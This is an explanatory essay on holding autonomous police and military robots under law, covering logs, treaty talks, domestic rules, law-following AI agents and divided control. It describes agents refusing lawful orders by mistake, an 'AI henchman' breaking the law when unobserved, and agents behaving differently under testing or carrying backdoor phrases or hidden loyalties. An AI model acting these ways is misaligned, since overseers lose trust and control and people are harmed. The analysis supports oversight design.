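Machines can record what they do, which might make it easier to hold people to account. In Oimann's summary, the legal scholar Dan Saxon suggests that recordings from autonomous drones may eventually make it easier to prove individual criminal guilt. In the protest case, a log would be much more reliable than an officer's memory of a chaotic evening. It could show what the camera filmed, when the alert appeared and which screen the operator had open. The log could clear the operator, or show that the commander had ignored a dozen earlier false alerts.

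Oimann replies that tracing the causes of an event does not settle who deserves the blame for it. Some causes may also remain hidden. According to Human Rights Watch, no one can currently document the steps by which a deep learning system reaches a decision. A log might show that the software classified the cane as a weapon with 93 percent confidence, but not why.

Even a complete log does not help the woman if she cannot see it. The police department would probably hold it, perhaps on the manufacturer's servers. She could demand it in a lawsuit if a judge let the case go far enough, a prosecutor could obtain a warrant, and a journalist could file a public records request. The long disputes over Dallas's records of the robot killing and Chula Vista's drone footage showed that these methods can be slow.

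Independent investigators can use recordings to explain transport accidents. French investigators examined Flight 447's flight recorders and published their findings, including that sensors had frozen. In the Uber case, federal investigators described the software failures only two months after the crash. No comparable federal agency routinely investigates injuries caused by police robots. Military records are even harder to obtain, and the Pentagon would initially hold the targeting records that the Senate's defence bill would require.

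Recordings can also strengthen a government's control over its own enforcers, because supervisors can check the recordings for signs that someone quietly refused an order, while the public sees only what the department releases or a court forces it to disclose. If a president sent orders directly to robots, his own government would hold the evidence against him. A judge could order the government to hand it over, but enforcing that order would require people willing to act against the president, as enforcing the warrant for Yoon's arrest did.

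## Proposals to keep robotic force under law

Lawsuits and prosecutions begin only after a machine has hurt someone, and a government that runs its own robots may be able to ignore the verdict. To limit the machines beforehand, governments could agree on a treaty, restrict armed robots at home, build machines that refuse unlawful orders, or divide control among several people. The treaty has received the most diplomatic effort, but it would probably do the least to protect crowds from their own country's police.

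### Meaningful human control

Many treaty supporters want the law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013, and states have never agreed on a definition. Most proposed definitions require the person using a weapon to understand how it works and what it is likely to hit, to limit where and for how long it operates, and to be able to step in if circumstances change.

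This standard concerns how much a person really decides, so it can classify a case differently from the loop labels. Suppose a naval officer fires a homing missile at a warship with no other vessels nearby. Nobody can call the missile back, but the officer has considerable control because he knows what is in the area and the flight lasts only a few minutes. The Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names was formally in the loop but had little control, because he could barely check whether the program was right.

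The standard of meaningful control does not protect against an official who deliberately misuses robots. A president who sends robots to seize ten named opponents meets the standard, because it requires a human decision but not a second human who might object.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed more specific limits. Its working paper for the Geneva talks recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that the ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict.

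The law of war lets armies attack an object because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature. A school becomes one by use if soldiers fire from it, and stops being one when they leave. The proposed limit would let an autonomous weapon attack the tank but not the school. This makes technical sense because software can learn a tank's shape more easily than it can tell whether soldiers are still inside a building. The tank's crew might still die, since the ban on weapons that look for people doesn't cover weapons that kill people while attacking an object.

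If the ban on targeting people applied to policing, it would prohibit the protest robot that shot the woman with the cane, but it would not affect remotely operated weapons such as the Dallas robot and the launchers in the West Bank.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, government experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The members hold a review conference every five years, and the latest met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

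Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to finish the negotiations within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). They argued that armies were already testing and deploying these weapons and that further delay would let the weapons become established.

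The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

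Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition had already made diplomats doubtful about the outcome in September. In earlier rounds both governments had argued that the existing law of war was enough, and the United States had favoured voluntary good practices. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to open formal negotiations to Russia, while Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that summarized Reuters' reporting, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Both accounts can be right because the convention works by consensus. One objection is enough to block a proposal, so other opponents can let the most outspoken country take the blame.

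Supporters were far more numerous. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The second number overstates support for a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a voluntary declaration.

The General Assembly decides by vote, so supporters could negotiate a treaty there without Russian or American consent. In the 1990s, supporters of a landmine ban gave up on consensus and wrote their own treaty, which the United States and Russia never joined. Members can also leave such treaties, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do with the landmine ban in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore change the behaviour of many armies without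 binding those developing the most advanced machines.

### Why the convention stops short of policing

The convention originally covered mainly wars between states. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars, for countries that accept the amendment, but excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". The convention therefore does not cover ordinary policing or the suppression of protests.

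Negotiators could change this for autonomous weapons, because the amendment lets later protocols set a different scope. That is unlikely, because the new mandate centres on the law of war. States have also exempted their police from weapons bans before. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on rioters.

A protocol would cover some domestic repression, because a government's fight against an organized rebellion on its own territory could amount to a civil war, to which the protocol would apply. If the government called its opponents an armed group, it could claim the law of war's wider permission to kill, but it would also accept the limits on autonomous weapons. If it called them rioters, it would avoid the protocol but would have to follow the stricter rules on police force.

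A treaty could also help indirectly. If it kept an army from buying robots designed to hunt people, the country's ruler could not turn them on a crowd. But remotely operated robots would remain legal, and they might need only a software update to select targets themselves.

### Rules for armed robots at home

National and local rules can apply to policing directly. Sinclair proposes three for American police:

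- A remotely operated or semi-autonomous robot on patrol with a human partner may use reasonable force, including deadly force.
- A fully autonomous robot working with a human may generally use less-lethal weapons.
- A fully autonomous robot should not carry weapons designed only to kill.

He would add strict civil liability for an autonomous police robot's errors in using lethal force, so that the victim's family would not have to prove anyone was careless.

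The first rule would probably have allowed the Dallas killing, because officers were on the scene and controlled the robot throughout. Sinclair's joint patrol has a human partner on the spot, so the second rule would bar the four protest robots if their only human partner was an operator in a control room. The police could comply by sending one officer on foot, but that officer would have been no better able than the operator to stop the shot in two seconds. Strict liability would not have helped the injured woman either, because the robot did not use lethal force.

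The third rule has a loophole. Police use explosives to break through doors, so the pound of explosive in Dallas was not designed only to kill, and neither is a heavy vehicle that could run someone over. Sinclair acknowledges that less-lethal weapons can also kill. A rule based on how much harm a weapon could do would be harder to evade than one based on its intended purpose.

The bodies that adopt such rules can repeal them. A city council, such as San Francisco's, can repeal its own ban by an ordinary vote. Rules for police also don't bind soldiers, and the Insurrection Act lets an American president use troops at home in some circumstances.

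A national law could close that gap by forbidding every part of the government, including soldiers and police, to switch on an autonomous weapon against people within the country. UN human rights bodies have called on states to renounce such weapons at assemblies, but this would leave out house searches, arrests and prisons. The law would need an exception for defence against a foreign attack, which a government could abuse by describing protesters as foreign agents.

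Enforcement would also be difficult because a bystander cannot see whether a person or a program is aiming a robot's gun. Inspectors would need access to the software and its records. A ban on all armed robots in domestic operations, including remotely operated ones, would be much easier to check because residents could photograph a violation. But it would also rule out robots that could end some standoffs without endangering officers.

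### Machines built to follow the law

All these rules depend on officials obeying them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building obedience to the law into the machines. The paper covers AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do anything on a computer as competently as a human expert. Such systems do not fully exist yet, but a government could eventually use them to investigate suspects, run prisons, operate military drones and give orders to human soldiers.

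Proponents of law-following AI use the term "AI henchman" for an agent loyal only to the person it serves. It would break the law whenever that helped this person and detection seemed unlikely. A law-following agent would also be loyal, but it would refuse to act illegally. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal borrows from the ordinary law of agency, under which employees remain accountable for breaking the law even on an employer's behalf.

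One proposal would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties under the law but not necessarily any rights. An example used to support it concerns a prisoner who will lose his sight without daily medicine. To punish him for disrespect, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the treatment. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and in some states the government itself is immune.

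Current AI models can read statutes and court decisions and reason about them with some reliability, so developers could train them on the law as it is written. Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) insist that AI agents be required to follow the law when they exercise the government's most coercive domestic powers, including surveillance, law enforcement and imprisonment. Congress could refuse to fund agents for this work until the government had shown, by a specified test, that they follow the law. Chips that run only certified agents could add a technical barrier.

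A test might not be enough, since an aspiring dictator would need only one version of the software that passed it and still obeyed him. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent behaves as well unobserved as it does under examination, and that it has no hidden backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its legal limits.

The approach also depends on the law being worth following. If a legislature loyal to the ruler makes it a crime to attend an unauthorized meeting, law-following robots will help arrest everyone who goes. Human police have sometimes chosen not to enforce such laws.

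### One disputed order

A law-following agent should refuse a clearly illegal order, such as one to assassinate a politician. Many of the orders that matter most in a political crisis are harder to judge because they are lawful on one reading of the law and unlawful on another.

Suppose an American president declares that a mostly peaceful protest around a federal courthouse is an insurrection. At 9 p.m. he orders the AI agent in command of the army's robots to clear the square with tear gas by 10 p.m. The Insurrection Act lets him use troops if he considers that unlawful obstructions make it impracticable to enforce federal law through ordinary court proceedings. The governor says the police can cope. The president's lawyers call the order lawful, and no court has ruled on it.

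O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways to settle legal questions of this kind, which would lead to different results here.

| Who settles the question | What the agent does at 9 p.m. | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, using its own reading of the law | Obeys or refuses according to that reading | It may reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyer would accept |
| The agent, by predicting what a court would decide | Obeys if it expects a court to uphold the order | Many legal limits on the president never come before a court |
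| The president or his lawyers | Obeys | The president approves his own order |
| Three judges chosen at random from around the country | Waits, if its rules require that | The judges may need more than an hour |

Predicting a court's decision has the advantage of relying on an authority that people already accept, but the agent would need to know how certain to be. If it sees a 60 percent chance that a court would uphold the order to clear the square, it obeys under a rule that requires more than 50 percent and refuses under one that requires 90 percent, so whoever sets the threshold largely decides the case in advance. The agent would also have to ignore some ways of winning in court, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence.

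The president can make a legal argument that he has the last word on what the law requires, because his interpretations can bind the rest of the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan believe that Congress could still require law-following agents, but they worry that the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power. If the president's view always prevailed, the agents would refuse only orders he considered illegal.

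The panel is the best of the four because neither the president nor the machine decides. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest it for disputes about the law governing such agents, partly so that no single judge could redirect every machine in the country. Congress would still have to say what the agents should do while the judges deliberate. Waiting does little harm in this case, since the protesters just stay in the square for another night, but people could die during the delay if someone in the crowd were shooting. A sensible rule would make the agent wait unless force was necessary to stop an immediate threat to life. The president could then claim that such a threat existed, so the agent would need independent evidence to check his claim.

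Human soldiers face a less demanding standard. American military law presumes orders are lawful and expects soldiers to refuse only clearly unlawful ones. An agent held to the same standard would probably clear the square but would refuse to shoot peaceful protesters.

Colonel Kim in Seoul delayed the helicopters by asking what they were for, without having to decide whether martial law was legal. Engineers could similarly design a robot to require a written purpose and the name of a responsible officer, and to send both to a court before it moves. The software for this could be much simpler than a law-following agent.

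### When a machine refuses wrongly

A weapon that can refuse a person's order seems to violate a requirement that people control weapons. The conflict is smaller when the machine can only decline to use force, because treaty supporters mainly fear machines that attack without a human decision. But withholding force can also determine who governs. If robots guarding a parliament misapplied the law and refused to stop armed men from entering, the attackers could seize the building.

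Mistaken refusals might be common even if the software were quite accurate. Suppose officers give 1,000 orders in a year and five of them are unlawful. A machine that refuses 80 percent of unlawful orders and 2 percent of lawful ones would refuse four unlawful orders and about 20 lawful ones. Officers who found that five out of six refusals were mistakes would soon demand a way to override the refusals.

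A robot's refusal to carry out an order remains a real check if only a judge or an official outside the chain of command can override it. If the officer who gave the order can override it, the refusal is just a warning to him, though the record of it might still worry him. An army could accept the delay of waiting for an outsider's decision when clearing a square, but not when its troops were under attack.

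### Dividing control among several people

If no single person can use enough machines to seize power, the machines do not have to judge whether their orders are legal. Forethought recommended in 2025 that governments buy military AI systems from several suppliers and let nobody direct enough of them to stage a coup. In 2026, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* added approval by more than one person and geofencing, which disables a machine outside a permitted area. These rules would cover domestic use. For example, geofencing might keep the army's robots from working in the capital until a second authority unlocked them.

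Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one company's software contains a flaw or a hidden loyalty. If four suppliers each provide a quarter of the robots and one supplier's robots are compromised, the rest might be able to stop them. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that objects to an order, as the Pentagon did when it broke with Anthropic.

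A cap on the number of robots under one person's command would have to be low, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed robots and 1,000 could take the capital. If no officer may command more than 100, a plot needs ten officers. But the army has 100 officers with such commands, and a president who can choose among them needs only ten willing ones. The cap would therefore work best if the president could not move loyal officers to the capital at short notice and if the other 90 could intervene.

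Requiring several approvals has a similar weakness. The following figures assume that each approver independently has a 50 percent chance of accepting an abusive order and a 90 percent chance of being available and agreeing to a lawful one.

| Approvals needed | Chance that an abusive order goes ahead | Chance that a lawful order goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, who must agree | 50% | 90% |
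| Any two of three | 50% | 97% |
| All three | 12.5% | 73% |

Requiring approval from any two of three approvers is no safer here than relying on one, although lawful orders are approved more reliably. Requiring all three to agree blocks most abusive orders but also more than a quarter of lawful ones. The results depend heavily on who the approvers are. If the president appoints three loyalists who would each accept 95 percent of abusive orders, about 86 percent of those orders go ahead even when all three must agree. One approver from a court or a state government could protect against abuse better than several from the president's staff.

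### Oversight and the cost in speed

Divided control works better if outsiders can find out when someone breaks the rules. Forethought proposes that the government log all its uses of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, would be better able to examine secret systems, and whistleblowers could report concerns to Congress. Developers would let independent experts test their models for hidden loyalties.

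The agency under suspicion usually holds the police or military recordings, and these measures partly address that problem. Congress also has a political reason to use such powers now, because the Democrats who won both chambers in November will oversee a Republican president. But oversight is slow, and an audit would hardly have begun in the few hours that martial law lasted in Seoul. Audits are more useful for detecting preparations, such as a software change that removes a requirement for a second approval.

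All of these measures take time. Forethought concedes that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and says that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. A gun that defends a ship against missiles cannot wait for two officials to approve each shot. Governments could avoid most of this delay by requiring joint approval for a deployment, such as sending armed robots into one of the country's own cities, rather than for each shot. Domestic deployments of soldiers are rare enough that a few hours' delay would usually be tolerable.

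### A leader who removes the safeguards

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. But it argues that he could not remove some of them alone, such as government oversight and contract terms that the software itself enforces. Others would be harder to remove if they worked efficiently and had wide support. He might also consider a coup only if he saw a clear opportunity, which the protections could prevent.

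Forethought's own later article weakens the point about contract terms by noting that companies are poorly placed to police how governments use their systems, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Limits trained into a model would still work without the company monitoring its use, but a government could switch to a supplier whose model lacked them. Oversight by a committee or court also depends on officials complying with its demands.

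The argument about opportunity is stronger. A president who already commands an obedient robot force could act in one evening. If he first had to change the approval rules, replace several commanders and order engineers to alter the software, he would need weeks and the help of many people. Any of them could refuse, delay or warn Congress, and other officials would have time to respond while he still depended on human soldiers and police.
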